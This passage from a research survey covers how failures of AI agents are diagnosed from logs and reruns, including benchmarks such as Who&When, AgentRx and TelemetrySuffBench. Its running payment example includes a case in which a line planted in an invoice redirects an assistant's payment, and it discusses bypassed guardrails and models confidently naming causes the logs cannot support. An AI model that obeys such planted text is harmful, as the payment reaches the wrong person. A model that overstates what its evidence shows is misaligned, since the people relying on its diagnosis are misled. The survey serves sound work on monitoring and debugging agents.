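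An engineer can attach a probe to a broken circuit, but someone investigating a finished agent run has only the log. OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out the results that tools return, so the two values at the top of the table would be missing.

### Faults that come and go

De Kleer and Williams assumed that no component has a memory and that no fault is intermittent. Agents often have memory, and a language model can answer the same input correctly once and wrongly the next time.

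*A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (Hipler, Leucker and Rodler, 2026) extends the method to systems that change over time. Lola is a language for writing runtime monitors, which turn streams of readings into streams of verdicts. The system description is a condition that must hold at every step, and each component has a hidden true-or-false stream that records whether it is abnormal. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together, then finds the values of these hidden streams that fit the readings.

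The framework has two forms. The first assumes that each component stayed either normal or abnormal throughout a window covering the current step and the *k* steps before it. The second lets components fail and recover within the window, so a diagnosis also includes the time of each fault. Readings may be imprecise or missing. In the main example, an alarm system for a room that stores medicine, all the readings are missing at one step. If the monitor considers only that step, its diagnosis is the empty set, because nothing contradicts the assumption that every component is normal. Similarly, if the log in the payment example contains only tool names, the diagnoser has nothing to explain until Alice complains.

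Hipler and colleagues tested a prototype on two small circuits, one with six components and one with 14. In the second circuit, where faults can spread over time, the monitor was guaranteed to find the right component only if the window reached back to the step where the fault began. If the same held for an agent, a monitor that detects a symptom at step 40 would need a *k* of at least 37 to be sure of finding a fault that entered at step 3. Long windows slow the solver when faults can come and go. For one fault in the six-component circuit, the solver took up to 8.7 seconds per step with *k* = 5 and up to 136 seconds with *k* = 12.

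The experiments did not include a language model, and it is hard to see what rule one could write to describe its correct behaviour. The rule "copies the number from the contact tool" is precise enough for a solver, but it covers only this one task. Nobody has a full description of correct behaviour for a request such as "find me a good hotel near the conference".

### Constraints in place of a specification

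Barke and colleagues have a language model write the missing rules. Their system, AgentRx, derives some rules from the formats the tools accept and from the operator's written policy, if there is one. It derives others at each step from the user's task and what has happened so far. Each rule has a condition that determines when it applies and a test that the step must pass. The test is either a short program or a question for a language model.

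AgentRx checks a trace against constraints and records each violation with its step number and the evidence. In one run, a shop assistant tells a customer how many T-shirt options are available. AgentRx writes a program that counts the available options in the tool's reply and compares the count with the assistant's number. Another constraint, based on the shop's policy, requires the assistant to describe any change to an order and get the customer's agreement before making it. A language model then reads the trace and the violations, and names the critical step and one of nine causes.

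The current version of the paper covers 170 failed runs. They come from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated shop customers, from Flash, which investigates faults in cloud services, from Magentic-One, which works with websites and files, and from two earlier collections of failures. People labelled every run by hand, which took 62.5 hours in total. Three people labelled 30 runs independently, and their agreement was high (a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect).

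The main baseline is the same judge, GPT-5, without AgentRx's constraints.

| Source | Failed runs | Correct step, judge alone | Correct step, AgentRx | Correct cause, judge alone | Correct cause, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 30.8% | 47.0% |
| Flash | 42 | 80.2% | 82.5% | 58.7% | 65.9% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 32.6% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 46.2% |
| Earlier collections | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 46.7% | 59.3% |

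Barke and colleagues also adapted a method from an earlier benchmark. The adapted method found the right step in 18.8% of the τ-bench runs. Flash looks easy partly because its runs have a median of only three steps.

The AgentRx figures are somewhat optimistic because they show the best of several configurations for each measure, chosen on the same runs used to score them. The best step accuracy on Flash came from giving the judge a checklist of questions about each cause but no violations. The gains also depend on the model. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the constraints and judged the runs, including the violations raised accuracy on causes by 6 to 9 percentage points on τ-bench and Flash but made little consistent difference on the other two sources.

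Reiter's theory assumes that the system description is true, so a contradiction always means that a component is faulty. But a constraint written by a language model can be wrong. The T-shirt program looks for a number directly before the word "available" and otherwise takes the first number in the message. If the assistant wrote "In the 2 colours you like, we have 10 T-shirts in stock", the program would compare the 2 with the true count and report a violation. In Reiter's terms, the constraint should be a component too. A violation then gives the conflict {constraint, model} and supports two diagnoses, a faulty constraint or a faulty model, but doesn't show which is correct.

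AgentRx leaves this decision to the judge and warns it that some violations may be false. An optional stage removes constraints that look unreliable. The judge can still go wrong. In one Flash run, the real cause was an unreachable database, but most of the violations concerned the choice of query and pointed towards the wrong kind of fault. A violation can also be genuine but occur well after the real cause. One Magentic-One agent falsely assumed it had downloaded a PDF and planned its work around that file. The judge blamed a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51.

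AgentRx also returns a single answer. Its log of violations doesn't list the components each prediction depended on, so nobody can compute hitting sets from it. AgentScope, described in *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), uses similar checks and keeps every candidate failure with its evidence until the last stage. It then selects the one whose later effects best explain the bad outcome. For the misdirected payment, an investigator would want to see all three diagnoses, because each requires different repairs.

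### Several faults in one run

Hitting sets can contain more than one component, so they allow for several faults at once, unlike a diagnosis with one step and one label. *From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CEG-Agent, a system that draws a graph of everything that contributed to a failure. The graph separates anomalies, which are oddities such as a repeated tool call, from errors that helped cause the failure. Arrows show which errors caused or amplified others, and every error must have a path to the failure. Errors with no earlier cause are roots, which correspond roughly to faults in the sense used here.

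The accompanying test set, CEG-Bench, has 100 traces of agents that failed at web research, customer service or programming. Language models drew the reference graphs, and Yang and colleagues kept only the traces for which review by two models from different companies left no unresolved objections. The graphs contain 391 errors, of which 130 are roots. Fifteen traces have no errors in their graphs, and the other 85 have about 1.5 roots each on average.

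Yang and colleagues also estimated how much correcting each error alone would help, using a formula based mainly on the shape of the graph. Only 13 of the 391 errors received the highest rating. This suggests that correcting one error would often leave another route to the failure, although the formula does not test actual repairs.

Drawing these graphs is difficult. CEG-Agent did best with Claude Opus 4.7, scoring 51.6 out of 100 overall under lenient matching, which accepts similar descriptions, and 20.5 under exact matching, which requires errors to match in both step and type. Its exact score for the arrows between errors was only 2.0. Claude Code, a general coding agent, scored 49.6 and 19.3 overall with the same model when given the trace already divided into events. CEG-Agent's advantage was larger with GPT-5.5, where it raised the lenient score from 32.9 to 46.5.

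The low score for arrows is partly due to the reference graphs, which models produced. Eight human experts drew their own graphs for the same traces, and the reference graphs scored only 20.1 against theirs on the exact arrows between errors, compared with 76.3 on the errors themselves under less strict matching. The two sets of graphs therefore often agree on which steps were wrong but not on how one error led to another.

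A causal error graph also differs from a list of minimal diagnoses in that it gives a single explanation, in which several errors combined to produce the failure. The list for the payment gives competing explanations, and at most one of its three minimal sets is the exact set of faulty components. An investigator may need both the list and a graph, with several possible graphs where the trace is consistent with more than one.

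Yang and colleagues then had an agent retry the failed tasks with different hints. On the 36 customer-service tasks, it succeeded 28 times after a general note to try again, 29 times after a list of the errors and 33 times after a description of the failed outcome. The samples are small, but they give little sign that knowing the causes helped more than knowing the failed outcome. The success of the general note also suggests that many of the failures would not necessarily recur, whereas the classical assumption is that a broken part stays broken.

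### When the request is at fault

In case U, the address book contains two Alices and the assistant pays the wrong one. Suppose that, in the system description, a normal contact tool returns the number for each person with the given name, and a normal model copies one of them. The money should then reach someone called Alice, and it does. Reiter shows that if the observations agree with the description, the only diagnosis is the empty set, which here means that every component is normal even though the user did not get what they wanted.

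Adding the user's complaint to the observations doesn't help. "I meant the other Alice" contradicts nothing, because the description doesn't connect the name to the person the user had in mind. If the engineer adds a rule that the person paid must be the person the user meant, the complaint does cause a contradiction, but the diagnoser then identifies the contact tool, the numbering or the model as faulty, even though each followed its own rules.

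De Kleer and Williams distinguish troubleshooting from theory formation. Troubleshooting assumes that the description of a machine is correct, so any difference between the description and the machine's behavior means that the machine is broken. Theory formation, which is what scientists do, assumes that the machine is correct and changes the description to match it. Underspecification belongs to the second task because it is a defect in the description of what the user wanted, so a method that can only find faults in the agent's parts cannot identify it as a cause.

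The engineer can fix this by making the request a component, Q, which is normal if it identifies exactly one person. The rule that the payment goes to the person the user meant now applies only when Q is normal. The complaint then gives the conflict {Q, K, N, M}, so there are four possible single-component diagnoses. If the log shows that the address book returned two Alices, Q cannot be normal, so {Q} is a conflict by itself and the only minimal diagnosis.

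If the operator's policy also requires the assistant to ask whenever a name has two matches, paying without asking breaks the rule for the model. The diagnosis then becomes {Q, M}, meaning that the request was unclear and the model handled it badly.

This works for payees because counting matches is easy. Every request leaves out many details, most of which don't matter, so to write a useful rule for Q, an engineer has to know in advance which missing details could change the outcome.

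The results for AgentRx show that a diagnoser can easily miss this cause. Underspecified requests were the most common cause of failure in τ-bench, accounting for 13 of the 39 runs. Barke and colleagues report that the judge identified none of them, either with the checklist alone or with the checklist plus violations, even though the checklist asked whether a specific piece of necessary information was missing. A judge that always misses them can name the right cause in at most two-thirds of these runs.

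AgentRx's handling of unclear criteria may contribute. In the language-model check that Barke and colleagues reproduce, the checker ignores any criterion it finds unclear and passes the step if no definite violation remains. This avoids false alarms, but ambiguity alone then produces no violation for the judge to read.

The labellers also had information that may not be apparent from a trace. In one run, a customer asks for a black lamp and the shop sells several. The labellers blamed the request because it was too vague to lead to the purchase that the benchmark expected. Later, the assistant changes the order too early and locks it, so the customer can no longer exchange a backpack. Someone who reads only the trace could easily blame the assistant's mistake instead.

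CEG-Bench has a similar group of runs. In 15 of its 100 traces, the models that drew the reference graphs found no cause because they had only the trace, not the benchmark's verdict on the result. Ten of the 15 came from customer service. CEG-Agent never returned an empty graph for these traces, and with Claude it proposed at least one error in 14 of them. Claude Code, given the trace already divided into events, returned an empty graph for 11.

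Yang and colleagues do not report how many of these 15 failures began with an unclear request. In Reiter's theory, the right diagnosis for a trace that contradicts nothing is the empty set, meaning that no component is faulty. If the user still rejects the result, either the log left out the value that would have revealed the fault, or the description of what the user wanted was incomplete.

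## How well are causes found from logs, and which records matter?

Most experiments on diagnosing agents give the diagnoser a finished log and ask it to name the step where the run went wrong. Scores on this task were barely better than chance in 2025 and have risen a lot since. But they mostly measure how well the diagnoser finds that step, rather than the underlying cause, and they depend heavily on what the log contains and who labelled it.

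### Naming the decisive step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a new team of agents for each task, produced 126 of these systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other system is Magentic-One, whose logs have 5 to 130 steps.

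Each label names an agent *i* and a step *t*. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ<sup>(*i*,*t*)</sup> be the run that would have followed if agent *i* had acted correctly at step *t*. The mistake is a decisive error if correcting it would have saved the run:

$$Z(\tau)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z\big(\tau^{(i,t)}\big)=0.$$

If a run has several decisive errors, the label marks the earliest one. The definition describes an experiment, but instead of running it, the annotators read each log and judged what would have happened. Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours on this and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels until they discussed them.

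The team then had GPT-4o do the same job in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until it saw a mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Going step by step worked best for naming the step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%. Choosing a step at random would have averaged 11.6% on the same logs, and reading the whole log at once scored only 8.7%.

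Newer models do much better without any special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted twelve models directly. The best step accuracy was 52.4% on the short CaptainAgent logs (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 39.3% on the Magentic-One logs (Claude Opus 4.8). Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the Magentic-One logs. All the Magentic-One percentages are multiples of 1/28, which suggests a test set of 28 logs, so a difference of 3.6 points between two models would be a single log.

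Better methods can also improve accuracy with an older model. EMFA, the system in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), still used GPT-4o. It starts from the wrong final answer and traces the information in it back through the log, noting where errors entered, spread or were corrected. It also looks for loops in which the agents repeated themselves. It then uses these findings to shortlist at most four steps, and GPT-4o judges which repair would have made the run succeed. When GPT-4o drew up the shortlist without this tracing, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 29.4% on the short logs and from 32.8% to 19.0% on the Magentic-One logs.

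In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the internal activations of a language model as it read the log.

| Method | Correct step, CaptainAgent logs | Correct step, Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, step by step, without the task's answer (2025) | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |
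| Best directly prompted model for each kind of log (2026) | 52.4% | 39.3% |

A model's activations may contain more information about a failure than its answer does. Zheng and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, while the model's own best answer was right in 14.3%. However, the classifier was trained on labelled logs and the prompted model was not, so some of the classifier's lead may come from patterns in where annotators tend to put their labels.

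*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested a rule that always names the last step without reading the log. On the paper's own set of failures, collected with τ-bench's simulated customers, the rule was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of these failures, the agent stopped before finishing, and the convention was to label the point where it stopped.

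They also replayed all 596 failures, looking for an action after which the agent could no longer succeed, and found one in only 66. On those 66, the last-step rule did about as well as chance. They recommend reporting every accuracy score as a gain over the best rule that ignores the log's content. The methods they tested did no better than that rule on runs where the agent gave up, although several published systems clearly beat it on other data.

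Planted errors are also easier to find than natural ones. ReCast identified the right step in 91.4% of runs from Who&When Pro, a benchmark of planted errors, but in only 27.0% to 45.4% of natural failures. Training explains some of the gap, since ReCast was trained on other Who&When Pro runs. But GPT-5.6 Luna, which had no such training, showed a similar gap in tests by Jin and colleagues. When it went through the logs step by step, it scored 63.6% on the planted errors, and 32.0% and 19.0% on the natural failures in the two parts of Who&When. Random guessing is also right more often on Who&When Pro, about a quarter of the time.

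### Where a fault entered and which kind it was

None of these scores measures whether the diagnoser understood the cause. The Who&When annotators wrote a reason for each failure, but the benchmark scores only whether the diagnoser names the right agent and step. In the payment example, a monitor that identifies the call to the payment tool as the error would get the same credit whether the model made a mistake on its own or followed an instruction in the invoice. An unclear request can't be the right answer, because every label in Who&When is an action by one of the agents.

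Fewer benchmarks test whether models can identify the type of fault, and the scores on them are low. In the set of 275 traces with ten types of injected runtime fault, Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type in 24.8% of faulty runs, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing. No model got both the type and the location right in more than 22% of these runs.

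Several of those faults are visible only by comparison. A corrupted tool result, for example, may look reasonable to anyone who hasn't seen the correct one. Giving models a fault-free run of the same task helped them recognise some types of fault, and raised the share of oversized responses that a model recognised by up to 55 percentage points. It did not help with bypassed guardrails, where a safety check lets through a request it should have blocked. To recognise that fault, a model needs the policy and has to apply it to the request.

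*ATBench* (2026) requires three labels for each unsafe run: the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the resulting harm. The best model correctly identified the way the agent failed in 16.5% of cases. Three graduate students who labelled 50 of the runs matched the benchmark's answer 67.3% of the time on the way the agent failed and 84.7% of the time on the source of the risk. People therefore agree more easily on where a danger came from than on what the agent did wrong, and overlapping categories explain part of the models' low score. The remaining gap of about 50 points between the best model and the students is harder to explain this way.

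AgentRx's much higher scores, 46% to 66% on nine causes, described earlier, aren't comparable with these because each benchmark has its own categories and mix of failures.

### When experts disagree

Asking for one decisive step assumes that each failure has one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by hiring three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, to label the same 289 logs independently. Each expert marked every step as causing the failure or not, gave a reason and described what the agent should have done instead. They could mark as many steps as they liked and did not have to agree. The labelling took about 346 hours and produced a benchmark called MP-Bench.

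All three experts agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone had marked. Two agreed on another 27.8%, and only one expert marked the other 56.1%. In one example, an expert faults an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another thinks starting with code was fine. Both read the same complete log but disagree about what a good plan would have been, and more logging would not settle that.

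Some of the disagreement may come from oversight. The Magentic-One logs average 33 steps, and an expert spent about half an hour on each log. A mark from only one expert could reflect a different point of view or an agent's mistake that the other two experts overlooked. The experts never discussed their labels, so the MP-Bench labels don't show which explanation is correct.

The benchmarks' definitions can also conflict. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 5, and a fact-checking agent lets it through at step 7. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error is at step 5, because a correct action there would have saved the run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places the error at step 7 in such cases, because the system could still have recovered until then. An engineer might reasonably want to fix both agents, but a diagnoser that names step 5 would be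 marked correct only on Who&When.

A single accuracy score is hard to interpret when runs can have more than one defensible answer. Suppose every run had two equally defensible answers and the label was one of them, chosen at random. A diagnoser that always gave a defensible answer would score 50%, the same as one that was wrong half the time on runs with one clear answer. A method can also raise its score by learning which of two reasonable answers a particular group of annotators prefers.

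MP-Bench ranks the steps by how many experts marked them, rather than choosing one answer. It compares this ranking with the diagnoser's using nDCG, which gives most credit for putting the widely agreed steps near the top. A perfect ranking scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, sampled three times per log, scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One logs, where a random ranking scored 0.13. On the shorter logs it scored 0.79, and a random ranking scored 0.31.

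The MP-Bench paper attributes the poor results mostly to earlier benchmarks rather than to weak models. The evidence only partly supports this. The models clearly do better than chance, but the new measure gives partial credit, so its scores can't be compared with the old ones, and 0.44 is still well short of the experts' ranking. The benchmark gives a good reason to report several candidate steps instead of one. Asking three different models once each gave a better ranking (up to 0.50 on the Magentic-One logs) than asking the best model three times.

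### What the agents wrote and what they read

Sometimes the log lacks the information needed to find the cause. Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it read, such as its instructions, the earlier messages it could see and any text the software added to its prompt. Chen and colleagues reviewed the 184 failures and judged that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably find the decisive step from the outputs alone.

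Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and the coding agent SWE-Agent. A relay between each agent system and its language model recorded every request and reply in full, without changes to the agents' code. The traces also include system metadata, such as the agents' roles, prompts and tools. Chen and colleagues removed parts of this record and measured how well a diagnoser based on GPT-4o performed without them. The diagnoser could open any step and was given the correct answer to the task.

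| What the diagnoser could read | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without the metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper describes the difference between 17% and 30% as a 76% improvement, which is a relative figure. Removing the inputs causes most of the loss in step accuracy.

Recorded inputs help identify the kind of cause as well as the step where the error happened. Suppose an agent books a hotel over budget. If the log holds only outputs, nobody can tell whether the model ignored the budget or never received it because an earlier component dropped it. The agent's input would show whether the budget was there.

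Even with the full trace, the diagnoser was wrong about the decisive step in 70% of cases. Early faults were especially difficult to locate in Magentic-One, which often explores and replans for a long time before anything visibly fails. The diagnoser found the right step in 8% of runs when it was in the first third of the run, and in 52% when it was in the last third.

An experiment like this can't show why accuracy falls when the diagnoser sees fewer fields. The missing fields may have held the only evidence of the cause, so that no diagnoser could do better, or the evidence may remain in a form that GPT-4o failed to use. A tester needs runs that differ in a known way to separate these explanations.

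### One symptom, two possible origins

Zhu and Pu (2026) built such runs in *TelemetrySuffBench*. In each, a chain of simulated components has to update one record, such as a support ticket or an order, and then check the result. The components refer to the record by a symbolic name, and a registry lists which record each name stands for.

The faults are a type called delayed binding. At one component, the generator replaces the right name with another valid name. Nothing goes wrong at first, because no component has looked the name up yet. Several steps later, a resolver looks it up and gets the wrong record. The update tool then changes that record without any error, and the final check finds that the outcome is not what the task required. The payment assistant would have this fault if it wrote "pay the usual supplier" in its notes when the invoice called for Alice, and turned the note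 into a payee number only just before paying.

The faulty runs come in 108 matched pairs. Both runs in a pair have the same task, workflow, registry, symptom and ending, but the wrong name enters at a different component and step. Each of the nine kinds of component is the origin in 24 runs. Another 96 runs have no fault, which brings the total to 312. The generator records where it planted each fault, so the labels don't depend on anyone's judgment.

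Zhu and Pu produced six views of every run and gave them to five models: Claude Opus 5, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They measured detection with the F1 score, which is high only if a model catches most faults and raises few false alarms. The ranges below cover the five models.

| View | What it contains | Detection F1 | Correct origin step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything except the labels | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
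| Content redacted | Events, types, statuses and links, with all content blanked out | 78.9–100% | at most 0.5% |
| Metadata | Events, statuses, links, tool names and tool arguments | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |
| OpenTelemetry-compatible | Generic fields for identity, tools, observations, status and links | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |
| OpenInference-compatible | The same generic fields | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |
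| Structural | Event numbers, types, statuses and links | 82.7–100% | 0% |

OpenInference is a set of conventions that extends OpenTelemetry for AI applications. Zhu and Pu kept only the generic fields for both standards, so the two views have the same fields in this experiment. An operator who turns on the optional content fields could get a richer log than either view provides.

Detection was easy partly because every run ends with a check on the final record. The log of tool names in the payment example had no such check, and a monitor reading it could not detect the failure. The check does not show where the wrong name came from, however. Given the metadata view or either of the standard views, the models identified the update of the wrong record as the cause in about 98% to 99% of faulty runs. An engineer who followed that diagnosis would start by inspecting a tool that had worked correctly.

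With the full trace, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 found the origin in 97.2% of faulty runs, GPT-5.5 in 90.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 84.7% and Qwen 3.7 Max in 33.8%.

Models that found the step did not always identify the type of fault. The benchmark has only two types, a reference to the wrong thing and a reference that is out of date. The two models best at finding the step, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, scored only 76.0% and 77.7% on the type of fault (macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two types). Qwen 3.7 Max scored 39.8%, about what a monitor would get by labeling every fault a reference to the wrong thing.

 

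### Which fields carry the origin

To find out which fields mattered, Zhu and Pu sorted them into seven groups:

- identity: which component acted, and what kind of event it was
- decision content: the name that the component selected, and the kind of reference
- provenance: the registry, and any documents the agent retrieved
- relations: which event led to which
- tools and state: tool inputs and results, and changes to memory
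- verification: the expected and actual values in the final check
- final status: success or failure, and any error text

They then tested eleven combinations on 144 faulty runs that they had set aside for this purpose.

| Fields available | Correct origin step, range over five models |
|---|---|
| All seven groups | 40.3–100% |
| All except decision content | 0% |
| All except provenance | 9.0–66.0% |
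| All except relations | 56.2–100% |
| All except tools and state | 81.2–100% |
| All except verification | 39.6–99.3% |
| All except final status | 41.0–100% |
| Identity, decision content, provenance and verification | 86.1–100% |
| Decision content, provenance and verification | 5.6–61.8% |
| Tools and state, verification and final status | 0% |

Every model scored zero when the logs lacked decision content. Provenance and identity also mattered a great deal, because a selected name is of little use as evidence unless the diagnoser knows what it refers to and who selected it. But four of the five models did as well or better without the records of tools and state. Those records describe what happened after the fault, and they can lead a model to pick a later step as the cause.

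### Why a stronger model would not help

A short proof using the matched pairs shows that the missing fields, not the models, set the limit. To hide the decision content, a program with fixed rules replaces every decision field with the same placeholder and copies all other fields unchanged. The two runs in a pair agree in every field of the other six groups, so their views must be identical. Zhu and Pu confirmed this for all 108 pairs by comparing the complete inputs to the model.

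These are ambiguous pairs, so no diagnoser, however capable, can expect to score above 50% on them.

The proof doesn't explain why the models scored 0% rather than closer to 50%. In 98.1% of cases they named the step where the resolver looked up the name, which is never the origin. A model that guessed among the earlier steps would sometimes have been right.

The result also follows partly from how the test was designed. The generator creates a fault by changing the selected name, which is recorded in the decision group, so hiding that group removes the only difference within a pair. For another kind of fault, the crucial field could be elsewhere. For example, if two tools number their payees differently, the model's decision looks the same as in a correct run, and the evidence is in the two numbering schemes.

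Zhu and Pu also tested a second kind of fault, in which a component accepts evidence that it should first have reconciled. GPT-5.6 Sol found the origin in 92% of these runs with the full trace and in none without the decision content, but there were only 25 faulty runs. They also repeated the main experiment on 216 new runs and got similar results, but those runs came from the same generator.

Natural failures were far harder to diagnose. On 218 traces from TraceElephant, the five models found the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of cases when they had the full content and in none when the content was blanked out. These traces have no matched pairs, so it is unknown how many of the models' errors were unavoidable. The low scores show that recording the content of decisions does not by itself make natural failures easy to diagnose.

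### Whether models admit that the log is not enough

When two origins produce the same view, the right answer is to abstain. Zhu and Pu tested this with 72 matched pairs. For each pair, they prepared two ambiguous views, one with as few groups of fields as possible and one with as many as possible. In each ambiguous view, the model's whole input, including the instructions, was byte-for-byte identical for both origins. They also prepared two views with enough evidence to identify the origin.

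The plain instruction was to abstain if the evidence did not support a single origin. With the sparse ambiguous view, no model gave a valid answer naming an origin. With the detailed ambiguous view, the share of runs that named one anyway ranged from 12.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max. The detailed view contained no more information about the origin, but it included many more events that a model could name as the origin.

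Telling the models to rule out the alternative origins before answering (the contrastive instruction) helped three of the five. Each table cell gives the result under the plain instruction, then under the contrastive one. The column for unsupported answers covers the detailed ambiguous view, the column for unnecessary abstentions covers the detailed view that was enough to identify the origin, and the last column covers all four views.

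| Model | Unsupported answers | Unnecessary abstentions | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% → 0% | 0% → 0.7% | 93.4% → 97.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% → 13.9% | 24.3% → 34.0% | 74.7% → 75.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% → 38.9% | 3.5% → 7.6% | 74.1% → 86.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 38.0% → 25.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 38.9% → 26.6% |

The drawbacks varied by model. GPT-5.6 Sol became more cautious in general and abstained on a third of the detailed views that it could have diagnosed, so its overall score hardly moved. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max still named an origin every time and were right less often than before. On the new runs from the same generator, the contrastive instruction reduced unsupported answers for four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but again not for Qwen 3.7 Max.

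An operator who removes the decision fields from a log knows they are missing, so a few lines of code could withhold any claim about the failure's origin that depends on those fields, regardless of the model's output.

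## What does rerunning an agent reveal that watching it cannot?

Two causes can leave the same record but produce different results when somebody changes one input and reruns the agent. If a line planted in the invoice redirected Alice's payment, removing the line should send the money to her. If the payment went to the wrong person because the contact tool and the payment tool number their payees differently, removing the line will not change where the money goes.

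Suppose the operator reruns the misdirected payment against copies of the three tools. Suppose also that the assistant picks one of the two Alices at random in case U, always obeys the planted line in case I, and made a rare slip in case M. The table shows how many reruns would pay the right person.

| Change before the rerun | U (underspecification) | I (injected input) | C (composition error) | M (model error) |
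|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about half | none | none | nearly all |
| The request gives Alice's surname | nearly all | none | none | nearly all |
| The invoice contains only the bill | about half | nearly all | none | nearly all |
| The contact tool returns the payment tool's numbers | about half | none | nearly all | nearly all |

The log of tool names was the same in all four cases, but every column of this table is different. The unchanged rerun and the rerun with a clean invoice are enough to tell the causes apart, because each cause gives a different pair of results. An investigator who skips the unchanged rerun can easily blame the wrong cause. In case M every change seems to work, so someone who changed only the surname would blame the user's request.

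### Choosing actions that expose faults

Control engineers apply a related idea while a machine is still running. *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 1998) describes a controller that chooses its commands partly so that faults stay identifiable. Its example has a pump, a valve that can stick open or closed, and one sensor that detects whether there is flow. When there is demand, the controller must start the pump and open the valve, and when demand ends, it must stop the pump and close the valve. It can take the two steps in either order each time.

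The order matters for diagnosis, though. If the controller opens the valve before starting the pump and stops the pump before closing the valve, the valve moves only while the pump is off, so a valve stuck open goes undetected. If the controller instead closes the valve while the pump is still running, a stuck-open valve lets the flow continue, and the existing sensor detects it.

The method starts from a controller that allows every acceptable order and removes the sequences that would hide a fault forever. For the pump, the resulting controller may still use the uninformative order, as long as it starts the pump before opening the valve the next time. Designing such a controller is much harder than checking whether a system is diagnosable. Hu, Miao and colleagues (2025) note in *Active Prognosis and Diagnosis of Modular Discrete-Event Systems* that the design problem is EXPTIME-complete,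 which rules out any polynomial-time method.

An agent's designer can use the idea without the full theory. For example, the assistant could use the payment tool to look up the account holder's name before it pays. The payment doesn't need this extra call, but in case C the call would return a stranger's name before any money left the user's account.

An investigator cannot add a call to a finished run, so after a failure they have to restore an earlier point, change something there and let the agent continue.

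### Redrawing one decision

The smallest possible change is to let the model make the same decision again. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay* (CAR), treats a run as a chain of causes. At each step the agent has a state, which consists of its instructions, its tool descriptions and the messages so far. It draws an action from that state, and a tool returns a result. CAR can intervene at a step in five ways:

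- draw the action again from the same model
- force a particular action
- replace the tool's result
- edit the message history
- switch to another model from that step on

CAR keeps the recorded actions before the chosen step, makes the change, and runs the agent forward from there several times. The step's score is how much this changes the probability of a bad outcome, with a confidence interval.

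Redrawing one step also redraws every later step, so a harmless step can appear to matter. Suppose a support agent looks up an order, decides whether to refund it and then issues the refund, and that it decides wrongly 60% of the time. After a bad run, redrawing the decision lowers the probability of a bad outcome from 100% to 60%. Redrawing the harmless lookup has the same effect, because the agent then makes the decision afresh. Redrawing the refund call changes nothing. CAR therefore selects the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, which Shah calls the point of commitment. In this example, that step is the decision.

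This rule identifies a decision but not the reason for it. In case C, the assistant copies the contact tool's number exactly every time, so redrawing doesn't help at any step. A result like this suggests that the fault is in the inputs, and CAR's other operations can then test the tool results and the message history one at a time. Counterfactual checks for injected input also change what the model reads.

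For failures that require two mistakes, CAR uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among those who jointly produced it. Let *v(S)* be the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in *S* keep their recorded actions and the agent redraws its actions at all the others. A step's Shapley value is the average increase in *v* when that step is added to *S*, taken over every order in which the steps could be added one at a time, starting with none.

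Shah tested this on a synthetic model in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published total implies that each step goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. So *v* is 1 with both steps fixed, 0.3 with one fixed and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 with neither. Each step's value is then

$$\phi=\tfrac12\big[(0.3-0.09)+(1-0.3)\big]=0.455.$$

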